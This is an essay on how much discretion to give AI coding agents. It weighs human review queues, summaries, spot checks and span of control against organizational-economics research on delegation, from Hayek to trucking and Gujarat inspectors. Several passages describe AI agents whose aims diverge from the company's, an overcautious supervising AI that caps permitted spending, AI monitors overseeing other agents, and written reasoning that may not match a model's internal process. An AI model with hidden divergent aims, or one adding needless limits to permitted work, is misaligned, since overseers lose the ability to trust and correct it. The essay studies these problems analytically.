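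A company can shorten the wait by adding reviewers. With a second reviewer of the same speed, the average time to an answer at 58 questions an hour falls to about 1.3 minutes. A company can therefore handle the volume if it pays for enough reviewers, though the cost grows with the number of agents. These figures optimistically assume that a reviewer needs only one minute per question. If each question required reading 400 files in full, the engineer could settle three in a forty-hour week.

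Some decisions are too urgent to send to a person even when the queue is empty, because the person still has to notice the message, open it and read it. Queues add to the delay. If an answer is useful only within 20 minutes, then in the example above about 4% of answers would arrive too late at 50 questions an hour, and about 51% at 58. In 1973, Simon advised organisations short of attention to handle decisions with deadlines differently from those that can wait (quoted by Garicano and Prat). Using a model in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (2009), Patacconi found that hierarchies tend to flatten, with each manager supervising more people, as work becomes more urgent, at least when specialisation brings large gains.

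*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty for human oversight. Oversight requires people to monitor agents in real time and override them when necessary, which is hard when the agents work at superhuman speed and scale. However, a deadline justifies less discretion than it may appear to. If the coding agent can pause the copy without harm, there is no deadline. If the website is failing, the agent needs permission to take some holding action, such as making the site read-only. It doesn't need permission to decide what to do with the duplicates, because that decision can wait for the engineer.

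Knowledge that is hard to put into words is a weaker reason to delegate when the delegate is an AI agent, because the agent works mostly with text, though it may still rely on clues that it never lists. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the reasoning a language model writes out does not always match its internal process, so an engineer who reads all of it may still not learn why the agent made its choice. This is an awkward reason to give the agent discretion, because a principal who can't learn the agent's reasons can't check them either.

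Each question takes a lot of effort to answer because one file may matter only in combination with another, and 400 files form 79,800 possible pairs. To judge a single choice properly, the engineer may need to reconstruct most of the agent's context, and might as well do the work at that point.

But interdependence makes full referral fail only when no single number can summarise the outside conditions that affect each choice. In Van Zandt's model, the right allocation for each shop depends on the needs of every other shop, yet a division office needs only its own shops' figures and its allotment from the centre, because the allotment summarises everything outside the division. In Hayek's account of tin, the price summarises outside conditions in the same way.

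When several agents' work is interdependent, it may even call for a central decision, as in the Army's river crossing. But *When does coordination require centralization* (2008) models a company whose divisions must adapt to local conditions and also fit together. As the need for coordination grows, the division managers talk more usefully to one another and less usefully to headquarters, so leaving decisions to them can work better than centralizing them, even when coordination is extremely important. The managers in the model are self-interested and nobody can check what they say, so the result is much less certain for agents that belong to one company and leave readable logs.

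None of the four conditions improves an agent's judgement. A company that can't review everything can still run fewer agents, or tell them never to merge a customer record. Delegation is the best remedy only if the expected loss from the agent's choices is smaller than the loss from the slower or cruder alternatives.

### Asking for a summary instead

One reply is that nobody needs to read 400 files, because the agent can summarize them. Simon, as quoted by Conversable Economist, said that a new part of an organisation saves the rest of it attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An agent that reads 400 files and writes two sentences easily meets this condition.

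However, the saving comes from leaving information out, and the agent chooses what to leave out. The engineer who answers the two sentences therefore still takes only the last step of the decision.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current agents are built to show their processing on their own terms, in details that are long, dense and quick to change or disappear. It also describes anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before making their own. A summary that ends in a recommendation encourages this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which studied developers who use software agents, found that the developers mostly skimmed. They took the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, and passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. The paper regards these habits as necessary adaptations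 to agents that produce more than anyone can read, but does not settle which of them are safe.

Companies can try to decide in advance what a summary must contain. Garicano and Prat describe an old model of management by exception in which people work independently until one of them observes something on a list of emergency signals, and then everybody meets and shares what they know. The organisation chooses the list by weighing the cost of a meeting against its benefit. Similarly, the company could require the agent to report any change that would alter more than 100 customer records. The principal then regains the choice of what to report, but only for cases that somebody foresaw, and nobody foresaw the duplicates.

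A standard vocabulary for reports has a similar weakness. Garicano and Prat present a model, developed with Jacques Crémer, of a salesman who uses a limited set of words to describe customers' problems to an engineer. The efficient vocabulary has precise words for frequent problems and vague words for rare ones. This keeps the average harm from misunderstanding low, but makes messages least exact about unusual cases, which are the ones most worth referring to the decision-maker.

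Spot checks recover some of what a summary loses. If the agent has labelled several thousand records as accidental duplicates and 20% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of containing at least one mistake. Checking them takes twenty minutes at two minutes each. If only 5% are wrong, the chance falls to 40%, and the engineer would need a sample of about 59 for a 95% chance. Spot checks can catch errors in what the agent reported, but no sample of duplicate records would have revealed that finance had made a promise about them, because the promise isn't in the records.

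So a summary is a good way to refer a decision to the principal when they can say beforehand what would matter or can easily check the summary's contents. Otherwise, it leaves much of the decision with the agent while making the principal look responsible for all of it.

### How many agents one person can oversee

A manager's span of control is the number of people they can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors as a central question, but they offer no number. Research on human organisations suggests that the answer depends on the goal, the field, and how much reliability matters compared with cost.

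A simple queue gives a rough estimate of how many agents one reviewer can handle. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices an hour and refers 5 of them, each of which takes the reviewer a minute. Ten agents then send 50 questions an hour and wait six minutes on average for an answer. Twelve agents would fill the reviewer's hour, and their questions would pile up. If each question takes ten minutes to absorb, a single agent keeps the reviewer busy for 50 minutes of every hour and waits an hour on average for each answer. If one agent referred all 100 choices, it would overwhelm the reviewer even at a minute each. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reaches the same conclusion without a calculation. It says a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so the task becomes deciding which agents deserve attention.

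The span therefore depends mostly on how many choices the agents refer and how long each takes to understand. Tomašev and colleagues propose ways to reduce both. Agents would have standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo, but would need separate permission for each high-stakes task and, where appropriate, a human's approval. Before assigning a task, the principal would break it into pieces until the result of each can be checked, for instance with an automated test. Very short, safe and predictable tasks would skip the procedure because it could use more resources than the task is worth, which is the same logic as comparing c with b².

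They also worry that reviewers who receive constant requests may start approving them by habit, just as hospital staff stop noticing alarms that are usually false. They propose letting low-risk work run without interruption and requiring more from the reviewer, such as a written justification, when the uncertainty is high. That sounds sensible, but the system must first recognize which cases are uncertain, and the coding agent might be quite sure that merging duplicates is routine.

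Chains of agents make the reading problem harder. If one agent hires a second, which hires a third, Tomašev and colleagues expect that the human can't audit all of them. They suggest that each agent check the one below it and send a signed summary upward. The signature would identify who vouched for the work, which helps in assigning blame, but it couldn't show that the summary included everything important. At certain points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything done below it or stop and ask the human for new authority.

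Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study AI agents that send their questions to the same person. In one of their examples, an agent building a sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day, while another, building a checkout page, needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent in the model can search old records for its answer, ask the human, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The human is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

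Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is an even chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds half of the answers that are there, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. Eventually the agent should ask the human. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking sooner, because it can carry on while it waits for the reply. But Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that looks at each task separately is optimal, because every question can delay the other agents.

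The proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another by sharing the human. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial in which language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks. Good scheduling can evidently make much better use of one person's attention. In the model, though, every answer takes one period and is correct, which fits the question about time zones better than the one about the billing script.

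AI agents can also extend a decision-maker's attention by monitoring other AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that the monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that spotting a problem doesn't prevent it. It argues that the shortage of human oversight is worst for tasks that are easy to perform but hard to verify. A second AI agent could read the 400 files in minutes and tell the engineer whether it agrees with the first, but the engineer would then have two reports to weigh and still wouldn't have read the files.

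## Whether AI moves local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that sufficiently capable AI undermines both of the usual reasons for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. AI can codify knowledge that only its holder could use, turning it into records that anyone can copy, and it lets one decision-maker process far more of those records. They expect this to happen across the economy, and an engineer who sends a second AI agent to read the 400 files is doing it on a small scale. If they are right, local knowledge is becoming a weaker reason to delegate to a person or to an AI agent.

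### Who should own the café

Their model starts from the fact that no contract covers every situation. When something unforeseen happens, the owner of an asset decides how to use it, and keeps it if bargaining with the others breaks down. People therefore put more effort into a business when they own the assets that would make that effort profitable even if bargaining fails.

One of their examples is a café chain. Each café needs a shop with ovens and somebody who knows the neighbourhood's tastes, and in the model neither is worth anything without the other. Suppose the local manager can't hand the knowledge over. If headquarters owns the ovens and the two sides fall out, the manager can't use the knowledge, so the manager has less reason to acquire it. If the manager owns the ovens, the manager can still use the knowledge after a falling-out. Headquarters has the same incentives in both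 cases, because the ovens are no use to it without the knowledge. The manager should therefore own the café, which is close to Hayek's conclusion.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes local knowledge transferable in three ways. Companies can digitize and search archived records. Machine-learning systems can pick up tacit skills from traces of skilled people's work, such as transcripts and recordings of eye movements. They can also find patterns that no person could have listed, as in fraud detection. Headquarters could then know as much as the shopkeeper about the half-empty truck or one customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Once it can own the knowledge as well as the ovens, it can direct all the cafés and gain from coordinating their decisions.

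### When central ownership wins

Headquarters gains from coordination only in the cafés it has the capacity to process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

where:

- N is the number of local managers, each with one unit such as a café.
- K is the number of units whose information headquarters can process.
- λ is the coordination multiplier, which is at least 1. It is how many times more a little extra effort yields when headquarters directs units together than when it works with one unit alone.
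- α is local autonomy, between 0 and 1. It is the share of the yield from extra effort that a manager could get without headquarters.

Central ownership multiplies the return on effort by λ, but only in K units. Local ownership does not multiply the return in any of the N units, but it adds what each manager could earn alone. The fraction (N+1)/(N−1) comes from the rule for dividing the proceeds, which pays each party according to what it adds on average.

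With ten managers and α at 0.5, the part in brackets is about 1.61, and the result depends heavily on K:

| Units headquarters can process, K | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

A headquarters that can process two cafés in ten is sure to do better as owner only if joint direction makes effort more than eight times as productive, which few businesses can hope for. If it can process all ten, a 61% increase is enough. The managers know the same amount in both cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this processing capacity, K, and point out that by 2025 models could take in hundreds of pages at once, or even a couple of thousand, and look up more as needed.

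The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also be better below the threshold, for instance when headquarters' own effort matters a great deal. The formula therefore gives the direction of K's effect but not the point at which central ownership becomes better. The proof also assumes that all managers are alike and that the same λ applies to any combination of units. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence of centralization in retail chains such as Walmart and in the growing concentration of American industries, but most of it comes from ordinary information technology, not the AI they have in mind.

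### The exceptions they grant

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that some decisions will stay local. One reason is rare cases, because systems trained on past data do well on common patterns but can fail in the "long tail" of situations with little or no data. They answer that this objection conflicts with their premise that AI can do all human cognitive work. The duplicate records are a rare case, but a capable AI at headquarters could open the billing script and read it, even if the script wasn't in its training data.

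Delay over distance is another exception. Algorithmic traders put their machines close to the exchange, a drone may have milliseconds to respond, and a rover on Mars has to act alone because signals from Earth take minutes to reach it. This exception is part of the old argument about bad communication links, and it gives little reason to delegate to an agent on a company's servers.

Their third exception is closer to the coding agent's situation. Contracts between machines are also incomplete, and the machines add to the number of things that can happen, so an agent may need the right to act when something comes up that no contract covers. But an agent with a good link could report the surprise and wait. It needs the right to act only if nobody at the centre can absorb the report in time, so the argument again depends on K.

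Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention laws that require human oversight, and people's wish to have a human judge or pilot. In their slides for the workshop where they presented the paper, they considered whether AI might strengthen the periphery as much as the centre. They answered "maybe", but cited emerging evidence that single agents beat complicated teams of agents.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

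Several replies hold that local knowledge will not move to the centre, however good AI becomes. DBx (2026), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the AI company Thinking Machines. The company argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and that anyone who gathers it for a centralized intelligence will meet the same difficulty. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* stresses that this knowledge is tacit, using the example of a bank manager meeting a local business owner. The manager draws on experience of one setting and would struggle to explain where the judgement came from. This is a good reason to leave lending to the branch, but it carries less weight for the coding agent, which works from text.

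The economist Daron Acemoglu made a broader case in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. Hayek had written that local knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and Acemoglu infers that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. That inference goes too far for written knowledge, because an AI that reads the billing script and every duplicate record isn't relying on statistics.

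Acemoglu's point about change is harder to answer. He reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as with using it. Some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody can know how the new database treats a misspelled address until the agent has copied the first table. An agent that must ask before each step creates this information slowly, which is a reason to let it experiment on a copy of the data. But a central AI could read the results as soon as the agent logged them.

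He also argues that a lack of information was never the only danger in central control. Stalin had enough information to avoid the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million people, but he used it to extract as much grain as he could. This matters a great deal for organising an economy but less for a company deciding how much to leave to its own software, because the company judges the agent by the company's aims.

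### Knowledge of what the principal wants

McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin argue in *Markets, agency, and trust* (2026) that AI agents move Hayek's problem into the relation between principal and agent rather than solving it. On the blog Knowledge Problem, Kiesling illustrates the argument with a household that has an electric car, solar panels and an AI agent. Overnight the agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heat pump. In the morning the car is charged and the bill is low, and the family wonders exactly what the agent did and why.

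On this account, part of the family's knowledge goes into the agent's settings, and the AI model infers another part. The rest comes to light only when they see a result and realise it isn't what they meant. People often can't state their preferences fully in advance because they discover them by seeing outcomes. Better AI therefore makes buying and selling easier without making it much easier to tell an agent what to do. Kiesling adds that constant oversight defeats the point of delegating, so the household has to accept some decisions it can't audit. The authors want designers to make that trust reasonable through clear interfaces, sensible overrides and records that people can check.

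This reply concerns knowledge of what the principal wants, whereas headquarters in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model collects facts about circumstances and always knows what it wants. If the principal's wants form only as outcomes appear, moving every file to the centre solves only part of the problem. But the reply supports having the agent refer choices back to the principal at least as much as it supports letting the agent decide. An engineer who has to find out whether the company minds merging records will learn more by seeing the options than by delegating the choice.

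The test case, an energy project called TESS, is also an easy one. Each thermostat, battery or water heater makes bids that reflect its owner's preferences and responds to a local market price. The coding agent has no such price to go by. A family that dislikes the result can also change a setting after one cold night, whereas a company that finds out it didn't want its customer records merged may not recover as easily.

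### Knowledge moving outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could instead move knowledge away from the centre. Tacit knowledge is often held at headquarters. A café chain's headquarters, for example, knows about marketing and supply chains, while many of the local manager's decisions are already written into a manual. AI could give the manager headquarters' skills, making it possible to forecast demand and plan stock without the chain. Goldfarb adds that one person with AI may be able to do work that once took whole departments, and that AI is likely to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. He doesn't think this would necessarily be good, since it would also make cyberattacks and misinformation easier.

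Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that codification can favour local decisions, but think that strong interdependence between units will still favour the centre. For the coding agent, sending central knowledge out is often easier than sending local knowledge in, because the agent can search the company's records for the few facts it lacks, provided somebody wrote them down.

According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), an AI agent can reason only over what fits in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. The paper lists three constraints on filling the window: it holds a limited number of words, AI models pay weaker attention to material in a long text, and extra reading adds delay. A company therefore can't give every agent its whole archive, and a person or system has to choose what each one receives.

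### The human inside the headquarters

In the model of the café chain, headquarters is a single party. When AI raises K, headquarters takes in more and then decides, and the model doesn't distinguish between whatever does the reading and whoever has the aims. For the engineer these are separate, because an AI would do the extra reading. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the human limit on processing information as more or less fixed, citing an estimate that deliberate reasoning handles as few as 60 bits a second. If the engineer can follow two agents in ten, K is 2. It rises to 10 only if the engineer accepts an AI's reading, and its judgement of what matters, in place of their own.

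An AI agent also lacks a fallback that helps local managers in the model, because it can't leave with the database and earn something from what it has learned. This makes α zero and reduces the condition to λ > N/K. With an AI that can read everything, any gain from coordination is enough to favour the centre. With the engineer's K of 2, joint direction has to multiply the value of effort by more than five before the model guarantees that result. The remaining case for local control depends on the ratio of the work to the principal's capacity to absorb it. However, the model is about ownership and effort, and doesn't directly show who should decide a particular question.

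An AI model that learns from examples stores something like tacit knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ide and Talamàs describe this as making the knowledge "codifiable to machines but not humans". A company can then copy the skill to a thousand machines without any employee understanding it better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that knowledge has become transferable, which is true of transfers between machines, but the engineer can only consult the result, not absorb it.

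So a company can centralize and delegate in the same step. Suppose it puts one AI in charge of ten coding agents, with the power to settle whatever they would have asked the engineer. One decision-maker has replaced ten, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict, but the engineer, who knows no more about billing scripts than before, has delegated more decisions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar among the public, where language models already curate much of the information people receive and so shape what they know.

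In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is lower when AI agents can only advise, leaving decisions to people, than when they can work on their own, because human time is scarce. The least knowledgeable people gain more from AI that only advises, since it doesn't compete with them for work. However, the AI agents in the model have no aims of their own, so the model includes what a company loses by withholding autonomy but not what it might gain.

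### When a second AI is worth having

In the earlier example, the engineer's reading costs about $1,330, which is less than the $4,000 the company loses by letting a coding agent with a b of 0.2 decide. If a second AI reads the same files, has a b of 0.05 and costs $20 to run, letting it decide costs $270, less than either alternative.

That result depends on knowing b. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey chapter, compares training an AI to writing an incomplete contract. It concludes that nobody can be sure what the system is optimizing, because designers can't specify everything they want. If the second AI is equally likely to have a b of 0 or of 0.2, letting it decide costs $2,020 on average, and the engineer should go back to reading. If it is a copy of the coding agent with the same instructions, it probably has the same b, and the company has paid $20 for a review that would just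 approve the coding agent's choice. Ide and Talamàs have a related result about skill. In their model, a firm never puts AI in both layers, because the AI above can solve only the problems that the AI below can already solve.

An intermediary that only passes on what it hears adds little. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies uncheckable reports passed along a chain of people with their own aims. If nobody randomizes, the chain can't deliver more information than a direct report would. It can in some equilibria where people randomize, but a company could hardly plan on that.

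The company could also give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the coding agent's b is 0.3, so its reports to the engineer are uninformative and the company's loss is 0.083 when the engineer decides. If a second AI with a b of 0.15 decides instead, its aims differ from the agent's by only 0.15. The agent's reports then become informative, and the company's loss falls to 0.066. But the company could reduce the loss to 0.054 without the second AI, by letting the agent decide and forbidding it to spend more than 0.7 of the spare budget.

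A second AI can also supervise by setting such limits. Liang (2013), in *Optimal delegation via a strategic intermediary*, models a principal with little attention to spare, who fixes a range of permitted actions and lets a supervisor narrow it before the agent chooses. The supervisor does no harm if its bias runs in the same direction as the agent's and is no larger, but it does harm if its bias runs in the opposite direction. For example, a coding agent with a bias b of 0.1 might be supervised by an overcautious second AI that would always spend 0.1 less than the company wants. If the company set no limits of its own, the second AI would cap spending at 0.7, while the company's best cap is 0.9. The company's loss would rise from 0.0087 to 0.015, more than the 0.010 it would lose with no cap.

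In these models, the intermediary has no facts of its own, but an AI that reads for the engineer is most useful when it has some. It might see the logs of all ten agents and notice that one of them is rewriting the billing system that another relies on. No single agent could find that conflict from its own files, and catching it is the coordination gain in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's λ. But if each agent's 400 files run to five pages apiece, the ten agents' files total 20,000 pages, about ten times what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig thought a model could take in at once, so the second AI would also have to choose what to read.

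The engineer can check some of the AI's findings. If the AI reports that the billing script creates second records on purpose, and names the script and the rule that explains it, the engineer can read those two files in four minutes instead of spending thirteen hours on all 400, and still make the decision. But if the AI reports that nothing in the files stands in the way of merging, the engineer can confirm this only by reading all 400. An AI reader therefore reduces the time it takes to absorb a warning, but not the time it takes to confirm that there are no problems.

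## What firms, public agencies and armies did when communication improved

Communication between principals and their agents has been improving for well over a century, and there is some record of how organisations responded. A hundred years ago, an ambassador in a distant capital could decide even matters of war and peace, because the government at home was so hard to reach. Ambassadors today attend many events and rarely make a major decision. Nurses, by contrast, now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses these two jobs to illustrate Garicano's model, in which decisions move up the hierarchy when it becomes easier to ask superiors and down when it becomes easier to find things out for oneself.

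### Easier to ask, or easier to find out

Bloom and colleagues tested both of Garicano's predictions on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's approval, and who really decided about hiring, new products and sales. The managers didn't know their answers were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing.

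The researchers matched the answers to a commercial survey of each firm's technology. They used enterprise resource planning (ERP) as a measure of whether it was easier to find things out. ERP is software that puts a firm's orders, stocks, machine failures and staffing into one system for managers to consult. They used leased data lines, which link a firm's sites and carry its intranet, as a measure of whether it was easier to ask.

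Among similar firms in the same industry and country, plant managers with ERP had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than those without it, and plant managers with an intranet had about 0.19 less. If autonomy follows a bell curve, ERP would shift an average manager to roughly the 58th percentile and an intranet would shift one to roughly the 42nd. The two effects nearly cancel, which may be why the number of computers per worker, a common measure in earlier research, had no clear effect.

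Firms choose their own technology, so those that already delegated a lot may have bought more ERP. To address this, the researchers used differences in adoption linked to distance and price. Firms near Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP vendor SAP has its headquarters, were more likely to have ERP. Firms in industries that rely heavily on intranets were less likely to have one in countries where leased lines cost more. Both comparisons gave results in the same direction as the simple comparisons, though the estimates were much larger and much less precise. The evidence was stronger for ERP than for intranets.

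This result is hard to explain with models in which delegation depends only on differing aims. Under those models, both technologies should have moved decisions up to headquarters, because both let headquarters know more. Controlling for managers' bonus pay also barely changed the estimates. So the effort of finding things out and asking others seems to matter separately from whether headquarters trusts the plant manager.

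The study suggests that better links take away some local authority but leave most of it in place, at least when a busy human is at the other end. It gives no reason to expect the coding agent to have more or less discretion overall if it gets both an instant link to the engineer and a search tool over the company's old emails.

### What the computer in the cab could report

A communication link can let a principal check what an agent did or direct what it does next. Both uses can be studied in American trucking, where on-board computers spread between 1987 and 1997. When a company could not watch a driver, having him own his truck was a way to get him to drive carefully, because he paid for the wear from hard driving.

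Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, predicted that trucking companies would own more of the trucks themselves once on-board computers could record how drivers drove. A company that could check the record would no longer need to let drivers own their trucks to get careful driving. Baker and Hubbard found that drivers were more likely to own their trucks on long hauls than on short ones, and that driver ownership fell as the computers spread, particularly on long hauls. Drivers who did not own their trucks also drove better with a computer on board.

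In a second study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard examined when shippers used their own trucks and when they hired a carrier. The effect of on-board computers on who controlled the trucks depended on how people used them. Features that improved drivers' incentives shifted hauls to the shippers' own fleets, while features that helped allocate trucks shifted hauls to hired carriers, which can find loads for a truck from many customers.

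A truck's speed or position is easy to take in. A dispatcher can look at a map of fifty trucks and see which one is closest to the next load without understanding the road, much as Hayek's producer looks at the price of tin. The trucking studies are good evidence that decisions move to the centre when the relevant facts fit into a few numbers, but we can learn little from them about decisions that depend on 400 files.

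Bloom and colleagues draw a related distinction from the economist Canice Prendergast. Technology that measures results better should increase delegation, because the principal can reward good results and leave the method to the agent, while technology that monitors effort or method should reduce it. An AI agent's log records its method, and an automated test on the finished database measures its results. By this reasoning, a company that invests in tests will give its agents more discretion than one that invests in reading logs, although tests cover only what somebody foresaw.

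### Firms that had delegated before the 2008 crisis

Hayek thought local knowledge matters mainly because circumstances change. The recession that began in 2008 changed them abruptly, at a time when headquarters had telephones and email. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compared firms that had left more decisions to plant managers before the crisis with firms that had left fewer. It used data on 1,330 firms in ten OECD countries and, separately, on about 8,800 American plants.

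In industries whose exports fell, sales shrank by about 11.8% a year at centralized firms and 8.2% at decentralized ones. The gap among the American plants was almost the same, at 3.5 percentage points. In industries whose exports held up there was almost no gap, and there had been none before the crisis. In the hard-hit industries the gap closed after about five years. Productivity followed the same pattern as sales, so the decentralized firms weren't just keeping up sales by refusing to cut costs.

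Firms that delegate also differ from firms that don't in other ways, some of which might help in a slump. Aghion and colleagues controlled for many of these differences and also compared plants within the same company, and the result held. One weakness is that the American managers were asked in 2010 about 2005. But the international survey took place in 2006, before the crisis, and its results were nearly the same.

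Delegation may have helped because local managers could see what customers now wanted. The researchers used census records to count how many products the plants in each industry added or dropped. Decentralized plants did better where this turnover rose most. When the researchers controlled for turnover, the link between delegation and the fall in exports shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. The results were similar with another measure of turbulence, swings in share prices.

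In their model, the centre also does worse in such times because results become harder to interpret. Suppose a good decision about a new product leads to average sales of 110 and a bad one to 100. If luck moves sales by up to 5 either way, headquarters can tell from the sales figure which decision the manager made. If luck moves them by up to 20, a good decision gives anything from 90 to 130 and a bad one anything from 80 to 120, so about three figures in four could have come from either decision. A headquarters that planned to let managers act and correct them afterwards then often can't tell what to correct.

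The coding agent's company has the same difficulty if it plans to let the agent merge the duplicates and see what happens. Customer complaints go up and down anyway, so a few hundred wrongly merged contracts could go unnoticed until well after the company has deleted the old database.

The model also includes an opposing argument, that a slump may set local managers against headquarters, as in Espitia's example of the manager who is reluctant to fire anyone. When sales collapsed in 1920 and 1921, one senior manager at the chemical company DuPont called for a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis. Another thought the business would adjust better if each department ran itself. Managers argued for months while DuPont lost money on everything except explosives, and in September 1921 the company decentralized. General Motors went through the same slump and concluded that it needed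 tighter coordination.

In the 2008 crisis, the value of local information seems to have outweighed the conflict of aims for the average firm. Aghion and colleagues estimate that delegation was associated with faster growth only in industries whose exports were growing by less than about 8% a year. That condition held for two-thirds of their international sample once the recession had begun, up from 12% before it.

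### Cookies and supercentres

The recession study's findings could mean either that headquarters had too little time to absorb what plant managers could have told it, or that the managers knew things they couldn't put into words. In some retail chains, by contrast, neither problem was serious.

The headquarters of Mrs. Fields' Cookies directed its shops hour by hour. In the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe* (1986), founder Debbi Fields credited a lean management structure and a computer system that tracked each store's daily sales and staffing. As *Inc.* magazine described the system in 1987, a store manager typed in what kind of day it was, such as a school day or a holiday. The program looked up earlier days of that kind, gave the manager the number of cookies to bake each hour, and revised the plan as sales came in.

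The manager still supplied the local knowledge, but only as one entry on a form. Headquarters had worked out beforehand which facts would matter, and a cookie shop is simple enough for that to work most days. *Starbucks* (Allen 1995), a business-school case, describes the cookie chain as perhaps the greatest source of ideas for retail automation. Randy Fields, Debbi's husband, later ran a company whose software forecasts sales and plans production inside other firms' stores. He told the trade site Perishable Pundit that it all began when Debbi refused to open a second shop.

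Debbi Fields did not rely on software alone to oversee her cookie stores. The chain had grown to 425 stores by the late 1980s, and she still visited them in rotation, inspected samples of the ingredients, and closed stores for the day when the cookies weren't soft and chewy enough, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fields, Debbi*. Sales figures would have shown a bad batch only after customers had eaten it.

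Walmart is a weaker example of centralization within a firm than people often suppose. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention its Data Café in Bentonville, Arkansas, where machine-learning systems draw on detailed sales data from the stores. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, call the company an exemplar in monitoring logistics and demand, but their evidence mostly shows Walmart displacing independent shops. Walmart's store in Independence, Iowa, sold $10 million of goods in its first full year, while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. About a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. Decisions about what to stock moved from shopkeepers to a chain, which is different from a chain taking decisions away from its own store managers.

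They also model what happens when a wholesaler learns everything that a local retailer knows. Before that, each side controls essential information, so they split the proceeds equally and both work less hard than they should. Afterwards, the wholesaler can pay for the right amount of work. Revenue doubles and the total gain, after the cost of effort, rises by a third, but the retailer's share of the gain falls from half to nothing. If the retailer were an AI agent, nobody would lose a livelihood when the principal learned what the agent knows. That removes one reason people guard local knowledge and one reason to worry about centralizing it.

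### Inspectors in Gujarat

Public agencies usually limit discretion because they worry more about corruption than about ignorance. In Gujarat, a state in western India, the environmental regulator did not have enough inspections for every factory and chose which ones to visit. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded it to double the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of factories, and to assign the extra inspections at random.

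Doubling the number of inspections only slightly increased the plants' compliance. The researchers attribute this to random visits finding fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

Duflo and colleagues built a model of how plants respond to the risk of a penalty and fitted it to the experiment, to separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of removing the regulator's choice of which plants to inspect. In the model's simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The experiment measured the small effect of the random visits directly, but the threefold difference depends on the model.

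The same study found that the regulator had poor information on plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. So even fairly limited local knowledge can help a lot when the alternative is to use none. But the comparison is with a lottery, so it doesn't show that the regulator would do better than a central office with good data, or that an engineer should trust an agent over a short, well-chosen rule.

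In an earlier experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists had found the opposite problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) dealt with private auditors whom the factories chose and paid. The auditors had excellent local knowledge, since they took the readings themselves, but they also had a reason to misuse it, and they regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements, the reports became more truthful and the plants polluted less.

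### Purchasing officers in Punjab

An experiment in the Pakistani province of Punjab moved authority in the other direction, from monitors to purchasing officers. The officers bought ordinary supplies such as paper and printer toner for government offices, and a separate monitor had to approve each purchase before payment. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with about 600 of these officers in 26 districts (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2021). Some officers got more authority, some got a bonus for good performance, some got both, and the rest carried on as before.

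Giving officers more authority without a bonus cut the prices they paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality. The bonus had little effect on average. Authority helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus worked only where the monitor did not tend to delay them.

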